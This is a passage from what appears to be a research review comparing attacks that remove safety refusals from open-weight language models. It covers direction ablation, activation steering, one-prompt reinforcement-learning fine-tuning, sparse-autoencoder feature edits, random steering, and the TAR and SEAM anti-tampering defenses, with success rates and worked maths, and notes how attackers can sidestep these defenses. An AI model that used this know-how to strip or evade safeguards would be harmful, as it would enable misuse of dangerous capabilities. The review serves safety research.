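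They measured compliance with 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. StrongREJECT, a grader built on a language model, judged whether each answer complied. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a public test of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related science. These questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also reads the probability a model gives to each of the letters A to D, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. To measure quality, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade answers to 100 trivia questions.

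The table gives compliance on the biology questions and quality on the trivia questions, in per cent. "Tuned" refers to the 51 harmful examples.

| Model | Compliance: original | Tuned | Ablated | Quality: original | Tuned | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 58 | 67 | 80 | 58 | 81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 70 | 85 | 89 | 74 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 73 | 98 | 93 | 70 | 92 |
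| Llama 3.1 70B | 39 | 81 | 100 | 96 | 85 | 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 78 | 99 | 97 | 84 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 80 | – | 97 | 92 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74 | 51 | – | 69 | 55 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75 | 79 | 92 | 87 | 69 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 98 | 99 | 93 | 88 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 88 | 94 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21 | 92 | 98 | 97 | 89 | 97 |

In all nine models where ablation worked, it produced more compliance than any of the three fine-tuning runs, and this held for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Ablation lowered quality by at most two points in eight of the nine, while training on the harmful examples lowered it by 5 to 23 points. Neither method changed WMDP accuracy much, so both left the models' knowledge in place. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by accuracy to estimate what an attacker gets. For Llama 3.1 8B on biology, the result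 is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 after fine-tuning and 0.98 × 0.74 = 0.73 after ablation. For the fine-tuned Llama models, the estimate rises from 0.33 at 1B to 0.68 at 405B because the larger models are more accurate and comply more.

These numbers probably make fine-tuning look weaker than it is. Training on the harmful examples lasted only 4 to 24 steps. In all three sample answers printed in the paper, the assistant agrees to help and then asks the user for more details. A model that learns to imitate them may reply with a question instead of the instructions that StrongREJECT grades or the fact that Claude checks for, which would lower both scores. On Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuning on the same small dataset came within a point of ablation, so ablation's 25-point lead on Llama 3.1 8B reflects the training set as much as the method. The result on quality is better supported, since Kabir and Tiganj found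 the same pattern.

The two dashes in the ablation columns mark models where ablation failed. On the smallest Qwen model, no direction passed the tests for both removing refusals and leaving harmless answers alone. The team had to compress the 405B model to fit it on eight GPUs, and fine-tuning worked on it, but they could not produce a good ablated version. Dombrowski and colleagues say ablation takes less compute because it needs no training, but that saving did not help with the 405B model, where it would have mattered most.

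### Whether newer releases resist ablation

The developer of Heretic, a free tool that automates ablation, reports that the standard method works easily on older models but tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer.

The study used four methods on every pair:

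- The plain method removes the difference of two averages, as Arditi and colleagues did.
- MPOA also removes a single direction, after subtracting whatever that direction shares with the average harmless prompt, and preserves the size of each row of weights.
- SOM removes four directions, which it finds by grouping the activations of harmful prompts.
- ARA (arbitrary-rank ablation) estimates no direction at all. For each weight matrix it edits, an optimiser fits an update of rank 50 that moves the matrix's outputs on harmful prompts towards its outputs on harmless ones.

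For each model and method, Heretic tried 100 settings. Young kept the setting with the fewest refusals among those that barely changed the model's first-word predictions on harmless prompts. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that were not used in the search. The table shows the percentage of prompts still refused, with the older model before the arrow and the newer model after it.

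| Pair | Unedited | Plain | MPOA | SOM | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 42.7 → 38.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 65.2 → 67.8 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 27.3 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
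| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 12.2 → 21.9 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

Removing refusal became clearly harder in the OLMo pair. The unedited models refuse at almost the same rate, but direction-based methods left an average of 36.9 points more refusal in the newer one. In the Mistral Small pair, by contrast, the newer model refuses far more before any edit but about the same amount afterwards. In the larger Qwen pair, refusal after editing rose by an average of 10.7 points, slightly less than the 13.1-point difference between the unedited models. The Gemma average rose by 4.7 points, entirely because of 200 prompts that ask for malicious code. On the public test sets, Gemma 4 kept fewer refusals than Gemma 2.

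Even some of the large differences may be due to chance, because Young ran each search on the larger models only once. Repeating the ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a different random seed changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. When the analysis allows for that much variation, the OLMo increase is the only one that stands out under both of the study's statistical models.

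A more persistent attacker might also remove more refusals than the study did in 100 trials. Hugging Face already hosted an abliterated Qwen3.8-27B that refused 1.4% of the same prompts, compared with 14.0% after the study's best edit. Even for Olmo 3.1, the clearest case of resistance, a public abliterated copy refused only 0.7%, compared with 10.8% after the best edit. Both public models scored within a point of the originals on an average of five ability tests. *Fool's Gold* reports that such copies appear within days of nearly every popular release.

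Young did not fine-tune any of these models, so the results cannot show whether ablation has become less effective relative to fine-tuning. Newer safety training might make both harder. The results do show that an attacker can no longer rely on the simplest ablation method, which left Gemma 4 with as many refusals as before.

### When refusal occupies several directions

One possible reason is that a newer model's refusals depend on more than one direction. *Fool's Gold* states this as a finding, based on studies after Arditi and colleagues that examined families of directions and separate kinds of refusal.

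A toy example shows what this would do to a single-direction edit. Suppose harmless prompts sit at (0, 0), requests about violence at (3, 0) and requests about fraud at (0, 3). With equal numbers of both kinds, the harmful average is (1.5, 1.5), so the refusal direction is roughly (0.71, 0.71). Ablating it moves the requests about violence to (1.5, −1.5) and those about fraud to (−1.5, 1.5). If later layers produce a refusal whenever either coordinate exceeds 1, the model still refuses both, though the signal has halved from 3 to 1.5. An attacker would have to remove both directions, and removing each extra direction takes away something the model may use for other purposes.

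But if the later layers respond to the sum of the two numbers, removing one direction is enough, because the edit lowers the sum from 3 to 0 for both kinds of request. The activations are exactly the same under either assumption, so finding several refusal directions in a model does not show how many an attacker has to remove.

Young makes this point and regards the evidence as mixed. Piras and colleagues report that ablating several directions works better than ablating one. But Wang and colleagues could steer safety refusals along a single dimension, and Pan and colleagues found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B, with smaller ones that modify its effect. The comparison of old and new releases did not count the directions in any model, so it cannot confirm that their number has grown.

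Its results do offer an indirect test of whether refusal in recent models requires removing several directions. If it does, SOM, which removes four, should usually beat MPOA, which removes one. It did so on only two of the eight larger models. One was Olmo 3.1, which refused 41.7% of prompts after SOM and 65.0% after MPOA, as expected if that model's refusals were spread over more directions. Young warns that the study used an adapted version of SOM with a narrower search, so the method may work better than it did here.

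Part of the resistance has a more mundane source, a normalisation step in the Gemma and OLMo models. The output of each attention or feed-forward block passes through this step before it reaches the residual stream, and the step multiplies each number by its own learned factor. The proof that an edit to the weights equals ablation assumed no such step. For example, if the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), the output (1.44, −1.08) has no component along it. Factors of 2 and 1 turn that output into (2.88, −1.08), which has a component of 0.86 along the refusal direction, so part of the refusal signal returns. Correcting MPOA for these factors lowered refusal on all four models, by 3.1 to 19.9 points, but Olmo 3.1 still refused more than half of the prompts. On Gemma 4, where the correction helped most, it also lowered average ability by 21.4 points.

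ARA doesn't assume a particular number of directions, and it did best on the two newer models with this architecture. It also falls between the interpretability-based attacks and the fine-tuning that this comparison is meant to separate. An optimiser fits its update to examples, and the update has the form of a LoRA adapter, but ARA works on one matrix at a time and needs no harmful answers. A search with ARA took a median of 81 minutes on one high-end GPU, compared with 18 minutes for the methods based on directions. If a model resists the simple edit, an attacker can switch to something close to fine-tuning that still takes little compute.

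### Steering gpt-oss and seven other models

Adding a direction with a fixed strength is a cruder attack than ablation, and it has produced the most striking case of resistance. In *Breaking Bad*, an audit first presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) steered eight open models towards compliance in two ways. Universal Steering trains a small predictor on activations from contrasting prompts, derives a direction from it and adds that direction at every layer. Representation Engineering (RepE) finds the main axis along which pairs of contrasting prompts differ and adds a direction along it at only the most influential layers.

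Choosing the strength of the push is hard because the model keeps refusing if it is too weak and produces gibberish if it is too strong. Agarwal and colleagues tried strengths between these limits on ten requests, then applied the one that made the model comply most often to 100 others. They used xAI's Grok-4 to generate the requests and judge the answers, after GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had declined to judge them. The table shows how often each model complied.

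| Model | Universal Steering | RepE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed) | 91% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B complied almost completely, but the search found no setting that worked on the larger gpt-oss-120B. The larger model mostly refused at strengths up to 75 and produced gibberish at 100 and above. Size alone does not explain this, because the larger Llama and Qwen models complied more than the smaller ones under both methods.

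The rest of the table shows that a model that never complies under one method may still comply under another. Phi-4 14B never complied under RepE but did so 55% of the time under Universal Steering, and its smaller relative showed the opposite pattern. If Agarwal and colleagues had used only one method, they would have called at least one of these models robust. Both methods failed on gpt-oss-120B, which is stronger evidence of robustness than one failure, but both push with constant strength. Agarwal and colleagues did not try ablation, whose strength adjusts to each token.

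The audit did not include fine-tuning either, so it cannot show whether the 0% for gpt-oss-120B means that this model is hard to attack by any route or that steering is weaker than fine-tuning on it. Only the second explanation would count against interpretability as a tool for attackers. A direct comparison exists for the 20B model.

### Fine-tuning with a single prompt

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, removed the safety training from 15 models, including gpt-oss-20B, with a form of reinforcement learning that developers normally use to improve a model's behaviour. The attacker supplies a harmful request but no answer. The model writes eight answers of its own, and a second model, here GPT-4.1, scores each from 0 to 10 for how directly it does what the user asked, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. The reward is

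$$\text{reward} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{directness} \times (\text{harm} + \text{detail}),$$

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A refusal scores low on directness and so earns little, however long it is. Training then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero.) For a group of four with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.35, so the last answer gets about 1.7 and the others get negative values. The update makes answers with positive values more probable and ignores the rest. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions helps to preserve its other abilities.

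If all the answers earn the same reward, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The method therefore works only if the model complies at least slightly better on some attempts than on others, which may be why a mild request works. The request Russinovich and colleagues chose asks for a piece of disinformation, and their employer notes that it mentions no violence, illegal activity or explicit content (Microsoft, 2026). Training on that request alone raised gpt-oss-20B's compliance on Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harm, from 13% to 93%.

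To compare methods, the team multiplied each model's attack success rate by the share of its original ability that it kept, so a model that complies but has lost much of its ability scores low. This score averaged 81% across the 15 models, which had 7 to 20 billion parameters, after training on a larger set of prompts, and 79% after training on a single prompt. Publicly available abliterated versions of the same models averaged 69%.

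On gpt-oss-20B, the lead depends on the test:

| Test | Original | One-prompt training | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% | 70% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% | 18% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 94% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% | 96% |

Ablation is slightly ahead on three tests and far behind on two. The comparison also somewhat favours fine-tuning, because Russinovich and colleagues tuned their own method for each family of models but took the ablated models ready-made from Hugging Face. The results on Qwen and OLMo show how much ablation's outcome depends on the method and the search, so I would not read the average gap of ten points as a property of ablation itself. The comparison still shows that fine-tuning with one prompt can match ablation.

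It also changes how to read the quality scores in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which show ablation's advantage over only one kind of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models there were trained to imitate 51 answers that somebody else had written. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own answers, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, and Russinovich and colleagues report that the model typically stays within a few per cent of its original ability.

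Ablation no longer has an advantage in data, since one-prompt training needs neither harmful answers nor a contrasting set of harmless prompts. Hardly any attacker will care about the difference, because the few hundred prompts that ablation needs are free in public test sets. Ablation still saves computation and effort. It needs no judge model, and if a model does not resist ablation, a free tool can complete the process in under half an hour.

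## Attacks through sparse autoencoder features

An attacker could search a published sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features for behaviours that nobody has thought to isolate with contrasting prompts. Whether this adds anything to fine-tuning depends on how well editing the features changes the model's behaviour.

### Setting a feature to a fixed value

The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. To find out what a feature does, the team clamped it, which means holding its entry in the code at a chosen value while the model runs.

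Clamping is steering with a push that adjusts to each token. An activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, and clamping changes one term of the reconstruction while the error stays as it was. If the feature has direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and current value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, and $c$ is the chosen value, then

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

In the toy SAE from the start, the third feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and takes the value 5.4 on the activation (3, 4.5). Clamping it to 10 adds 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation, which gives (5.76, 8.18). Clamping it to 0 leaves only the error, (−0.24, 0.18).

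Removing a feature changes activations less than ablating a direction does. On the activation (2, 2), the same feature has a raw value of 2.8, below the threshold of 4.8, so its entry is already zero and removing it changes nothing. Ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8) would still subtract 2.8 times that vector.

Templeton and colleagues set features to multiples of the highest value they had observed. Setting a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Other features came closer to an attack. At 5 times its maximum, a feature for unsafe code made Claude write a program with a memory error that an attacker could exploit, which the unmodified model did not do. A feature for backdoors made it add a hidden way into the program. At 20 times its maximum, a feature for hatred and slurs made Claude alternate between writing racist abuse and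 condemning itself for it. Templeton and colleagues compare this to forcing the model to do something it had been "trained to strongly resist".

Changing one feature can therefore override safety training. But these examples are limited evidence about attacks, because they were hand-picked and come without success rates or a comparison with any other method. An attacker would also have little use for text that is repeatedly interrupted by denunciations of its own content. Templeton and colleagues weren't surprised that such features exist, since jailbroken models already behave this way. They were more interested in being able to find and change the features at scale.

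The SAEs had too many features to inspect one by one, so the team usually found these features by writing prompts about a concept and looking at which features responded. To find the unsafe-code feature, they fitted a linear classifier to the feature activities on secure and vulnerable code. This required labelled examples of two contrasting kinds, much like the method for finding the refusal direction. In practice, an attacker using an SAE still has to know what to look for.

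Developers can also use SAE features to strengthen refusal, though *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that this reduces accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) proposes a way to build SAE-based steering vectors for safety, but warns that reversing a vector's sign may make a model less safe.

### Removing the features behind refusal

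In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for the SAE features that cause refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used SAEs published by others, as most attackers would. They took 861 harmful prompts from Arditi and colleagues' collection and used a HarmBench classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful.

For each prompt, the search had two main steps:

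1. It computed the refusal direction and ranked the SAE features at every layer by how closely their directions matched it. It then removed the top ten per layer, the top twenty and so on, until the model complied. On Gemma it went up to 200 per layer. It skipped layers 1 and 2, whose features mostly encode grammar, because removing them produced broken text.
2. It pruned this pool to the features that mattered, using the probability that the answer begins with "I", as in "I can't help with that".

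The pruning test starts with the whole pool removed, restores five features $V$ and measures the relative change:

$$\Delta = \frac{|P_{\text{removed}} - P_{V\text{ restored}}|}{P_{\text{removed}}}.$$

For example, suppose the probability of "I" is 0.02 with the pool removed. If restoring five features raises it to 0.05, then $\Delta$ = 1.5 and the search keeps them. If the probability rises only to 0.021, then $\Delta$ = 0.05 and the search discards them. Prakash and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 and kept only the features that survived the search with three different random seeds.

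| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Different features kept, over all prompts | 2,538 | 110 |
| Attack success with these features removed | 33% | 70% |
| Kept features that were inactive on the prompts they mattered for | 1,656 | 77 |
| Attack success when the inactive features stay in place | 12% | 43% |
| Prompts answered after removing random active features instead | 5 | 0 |

The last row is a control. Removing the same number of active features at random almost never produced a jailbreak, so the chosen features had something to do with refusal.

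Most of the chosen features were inactive. Removing an inactive feature should have no effect, yet the attack was much weaker when it left these features alone. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the inactive features are backups that switch on when the edit suppresses others.

A toy example shows how one feature can back up another. Suppose feature A has the value 5 on a harmful prompt, its backup B has the value 2 − A or zero, whichever is larger, and the model refuses whenever A + B exceeds 1. Normally B is 0, so removing it changes nothing. Removing A raises B to 2, and the model still refuses. The model complies only if both are removed, so someone who tested one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

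After the search had removed the active features on Llama, 74% of the backups became active on chat-template tokens, nearly all of them on the marker that begins the text. The team then increased the backups' activations on harmless requests. Gemma warned that meditation was potentially harmful and, at higher values, called it illegal and refused to discuss it. Llama only produced stray uses of the word "no".

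Prakash and colleagues also looked for further refusal features with a factorization machine, a statistical model that accounts for pairs of features as well as single ones. This enlarged the sets to 2,702 features for Gemma and 556 for Llama, but success rates fell to 31% and 57%. They think the new sets no longer included some of the backup features.

The study explains refusal in more detail than a single direction does, but its method is a poor attack. The method starts from the refusal direction, which can already be used as a jailbreak, and produces a less effective one. The search runs separately on each prompt and takes thousands of passes through the model, and its success was measured on those same prompts. Removing the features also damaged the models' predictions slightly more than ablating the direction did.

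Prakash and colleagues also selected features using the SAE alone, without the refusal direction, by counting how many tokens of a harmful prompt activated each feature. Removing those features succeeded on at most 10% of prompts for Gemma and 7% for Llama. If an unlabelled number in the paper is a count, the unedited Llama had already answered 71 of the 861 prompts, or 8%, so removing the features did not raise the success rate on Llama.

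The labels would not have helped an attacker much either. Most of the features that mattered had labels about programming or punctuation. When three annotators used the labels and sample texts to guess which kinds of harm a feature responded to, their majority answer matched the feature's measured activity only 13% of the time.

### Random directions as a control

When steering along a labelled feature breaks a model's refusals, the feature's meaning may be irrelevant, because steering by the same amount in any other direction might also break them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Rogue Scalpel* by steering models along random directions.

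They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. For the SAE test, they took 1,000 features from Goodfire's published SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used a Qwen model to judge the answers and told it to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. People checked 100 answers it had marked as harmful and agreed with 94.

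The ICLR 2026 version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that the models complied with none of the harmful requests without steering, and with between 1% and 13% under random steering, depending on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with SAE features produced compliance in 4.6% of cases, the same as random directions. Of the 1,000 SAE features, 353 led the model to comply with at least five requests, compared with 387 of 1,000 random directions. The comparison is inexact because the random directions were applied halfway through the model and the SAE features a little later, but it gives no sign that SAE features are better at breaking refusals.

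The first version of the paper, from September 2025, made a stronger claim, giving 2–27% for random steering and a further 2–4% for SAE features. The revised abstract doesn't explain the change, but a likely reason is that the test settings differed. The 27% matches the rate at which Llama 3 8B answered malware requests when random vectors with twice the average activation length were added a third of the way through the model. The later appendix reports tests on Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors added halfway through at 0.75 times the average length. For Qwen 2.5 7B it uses 0.5 times, which is below every strength in the first version. Because the model, the layer and the strength all changed, their separate effects are unclear.

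The evidence for the original advantage of SAE features was already weak. It came from a single request about explosives, on which Korznikov and colleagues compared SAE features and random directions under the same conditions. On the full set of requests, the first version of the paper reported 11% for SAE features and 17% for random directions, but it tested the features on Llama 3.1 8B and the random directions on Llama 3 8B.

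### Why a random push can break refusal

The strength of these pushes helps to explain the result. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given activation. If the activation has length 1 and the push has length $c$, the result has length $\sqrt{1 + c^2}$. The next layer rescales its input to a standard length, which shrinks the original content to

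$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}}$$

of its former size. At $c$ = 0.75 this is 0.80, and at $c$ = 2 it is 0.45. Any signal for refusal shrinks by the same factor, along with everything else the model needs to write coherent text. That would explain why a stronger push breaks more refusals up to a point and then produces gibberish.

The vector's direction probably matters too, in a way that depends on the request. If only uniform shrinking mattered, every vector of a given length would break the same requests. In the experiments, a vector that broke one request was hardly more likely than any other to break another, and the best SAE feature broke only 35 of the 100 requests.

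Steering with SAE features doesn't seem to work through the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with that direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a perpendicular one. They suggest that steering interferes with later computations in a more complicated way.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, reached a different conclusion about vectors made from contrasting examples. Some of these vectors raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts by up to 57% and others cut it by up to 50%. Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap with the refusal direction. The two findings are compatible, because a contrast between two ways of answering can easily include some of the refusal direction, whereas there is no particular reason to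 expect this of an SAE feature for an unrelated subject. *Steering Externalities* (2026) finds that vectors developers might deploy for ordinary purposes, such as making a model reply in a set data format, also raise the risk of jailbreaks.

### What the control implies for attackers

An attacker who picks harmless features gains nothing from knowing what they mean. The attack works because the attacker has access to the activations, and random vectors can replace the SAE features.

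Some SAE features may still work better than random directions, because Korznikov and colleagues drew features without regard to their meaning, while an attacker would choose those most likely to weaken refusal. In the study by Prakash and colleagues, the chosen features did far better than random ones. Random steering sometimes broke refusals, while removing random features almost never did, because the steering vectors were about as long as the activations themselves and removing a few active features is a small edit.

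The result matters more for a hosted service that lets customers steer a model without having its weights, since an attacker who has the weights has no use for an attack that succeeds a few per cent of the time. Korznikov and colleagues used Goodfire's service to strengthen a feature labelled "brand identity" in Llama 3.1 8B at the default settings. The model then answered several requests it should have refused, often after a disclaimer or with the answer presented as fiction. Goodfire removes features linked to harmful content as a precaution, but that can't prevent this attack, because the feature's label is innocuous and the model still refuses most other requests when the feature is strengthened.

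Such a customer can also try again. At a 4.6% success rate per attempt, one success would take about 22 attempts on average if all requests were equally easy, but they are not. In the first version's tests, averaging 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same request produced a vector that raised compliance with other requests about fourfold on average, although it reduced compliance on one Qwen model. That attack works without an SAE but requires a service that accepts arbitrary vectors.

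### SAE features beside other ways of control

Refusal may be a bad test for SAEs, since many other methods remove it easily, but SAEs have also done poorly at ordinary control. Wu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called AxBench to compare ways of making Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs were not competitive. An attacker who wants a general change in behaviour and can fine-tune the model would normally do better to fine-tune it than to use SAEs.

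Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, who had earlier written *The Rogue Scalpel*, asked in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) whether the features in an SAE need to be learned at all. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions with part of the network held at or near its random starting values, then tested how well each could edit facts in a language model. One test changes which country the model places Paris in and checks that it still gives the correct language for the people there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

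The trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the best random baseline scored 0.73. The baseline also came close on how well short descriptions predicted when a feature was active (0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90) and on finding a single feature that identifies a given concept (0.69 against 0.72).

The baseline that scored 0.73 was not fully random, because each feature's direction could move during training until its cosine similarity with the starting direction fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to where it began, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$, so the features could still learn a lot. When the directions were fixed, the editing score was 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAEs. Learned directions therefore help with editing, but by less than one would expect if the SAEs had found the units the model itself uses. The experiment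 edited facts and did not test jailbreaks.

### What better dictionaries could change

The weak results so far may not show what a good SAE would offer an attacker, because the SAEs tested may have missed most of the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* contains evidence for this. The team tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three designs recovered 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, so design evidently makes a large difference. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. The team describes its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

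Real dictionaries have similar gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Specialised dangerous knowledge is probably rare in training text, so current SAEs are likely to miss much of what an attacker would value most.

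A better dictionary can do little to improve attacks that remove refusals, because ablating a single direction already makes some models comply almost every time. A larger dictionary might even make refusals harder to remove, because large SAEs tend to divide a broad feature into narrower ones. Anthropic's smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. If refusal divides in the same way, an attacker has more features to find and remove.

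Sparse autoencoder features are more likely to have an advantage over fine-tuning when an attacker wants a precise change, such as making a model write vulnerable code but otherwise behave normally. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on such code made models worse in many unrelated areas, which might reveal the tampering. Using a feature specific to unsafe code might avoid these side effects.

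Templeton and colleagues showed that such a feature can change the code a model writes, but they did not report what else the edit changed. Results on harmless features give reason to doubt that it changed only the code. Turning up a "brand identity" feature should affect only how a model writes about brands, but it also weakened refusals. The trigger experiment by Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can also hide a behaviour.

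### The missing comparison with fine-tuning

None of these studies fine-tunes the model it attacks through an SAE, and there seems to be no published comparison of the two attacks on the same model and test. The closest substitute is to compare separate results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack on Llama 3.1 8B | Success | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the refusal direction | 98% | Dombrowski and colleagues |
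| Universal Steering | 86% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples | 73% | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Removing SAE features chosen with the refusal direction | 70% | Prakash and colleagues |
| Steering with RepE | 57% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Removing SAE features chosen by their activity on the prompt | 7% | Prakash and colleagues |
| Steering along one SAE feature, drawn without regard to its meaning | 4.6% | Korznikov and colleagues |

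The studies used different requests and judges, so small differences in this table are not meaningful. The 70% and 73% figures are also not directly comparable, because fine-tuning produced one model that was tested on questions it had not trained on, while the SAE search selected features separately for each request. The fine-tuning figure probably understates what fine-tuning can achieve, because the training run was so short.

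Nothing here suggests, even on assumptions that favour SAEs, that an SAE helps an attacker remove refusals from a model they can already fine-tune. A direct test on refusal would probably only confirm this. Comparing the two methods on a narrow behaviour, such as writing unsafe code, would be more useful. Both methods would have equal budgets and be tested on new tasks that neither had used, and the model would be checked broadly for other changes.

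## Models trained to resist fine-tuning

The comparisons so far involved models that are easy to fine-tune, but some researchers have trained models to keep their safeguards when an attacker fine-tunes them. If this defense works, an attack that doesn't train the model could succeed where fine-tuning fails, which would be the clearest advantage interpretability could give an attacker.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) ablated refusal in models protected by two safeguards against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM. This greatly raised the attack success rate in most of their tests.

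### How TAR and SEAM work

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, rehearses the attack. At each step of safety training, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy will be less harmful. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[R(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda K(\theta).$$

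Here $\theta$ stands for the weights the developer will release, $a$ for a simulated attack and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after that attack. $R$ is large when the attacked model favours harmful answers over refusals. $K$ is large when the model predicts harmless text badly or its activations on that text move away from the original model's. If a model has $R$ = 0.1 before an attack and 0.8 after it, TAR tries to reduce the 0.8. The simulated attacks are short, between 4 and 16 steps in the models that Kuo and colleagues trained.

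SEAM lets the attacker train but tries to make the training ruin the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built it around gradients, the directions in which a small change to the weights raises the model's error fastest. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient. If the gradients for harmful and harmless examples point in opposite directions, a step that improves the harmful answers makes the harmless ones worse. SEAM minimises

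$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAM}}(\theta) = -\log \ell_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\cos(\mathbf{g}_{\text{harm}}, \mathbf{g}_{\text{benign}}).$$

The first term rewards a large error $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ on harmful answers, so that an attacker has to reduce that error further. The second keeps the model good at refusing, and the third pushes the two gradients apart.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with a harmless gradient of (1, 0) and a harmful gradient of (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them is −0.6. An attacker who takes a step of size 0.1 against the harmful gradient moves the weights by (0.06, −0.08), which lowers the harmful error by about 0.1 and raises the harmless error by 0.06. After many such steps, the model complies with harmful requests but is no longer very useful.

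Unless the two gradients are exactly opposite, some small steps avoid the trap by lowering both errors. In the example, the gradients add up to (0.4, 0.8), and a step in the opposite direction, (−0.04, −0.08), lowers each error by 0.04. An attacker can look for such steps by mixing harmless examples into the training data.

Both safeguards protect against training. Ablation also changes the weights, but it computes the change from average activations rather than by following a harmful gradient, so neither safeguard's loss directly penalises it.

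### Ablating the protected models

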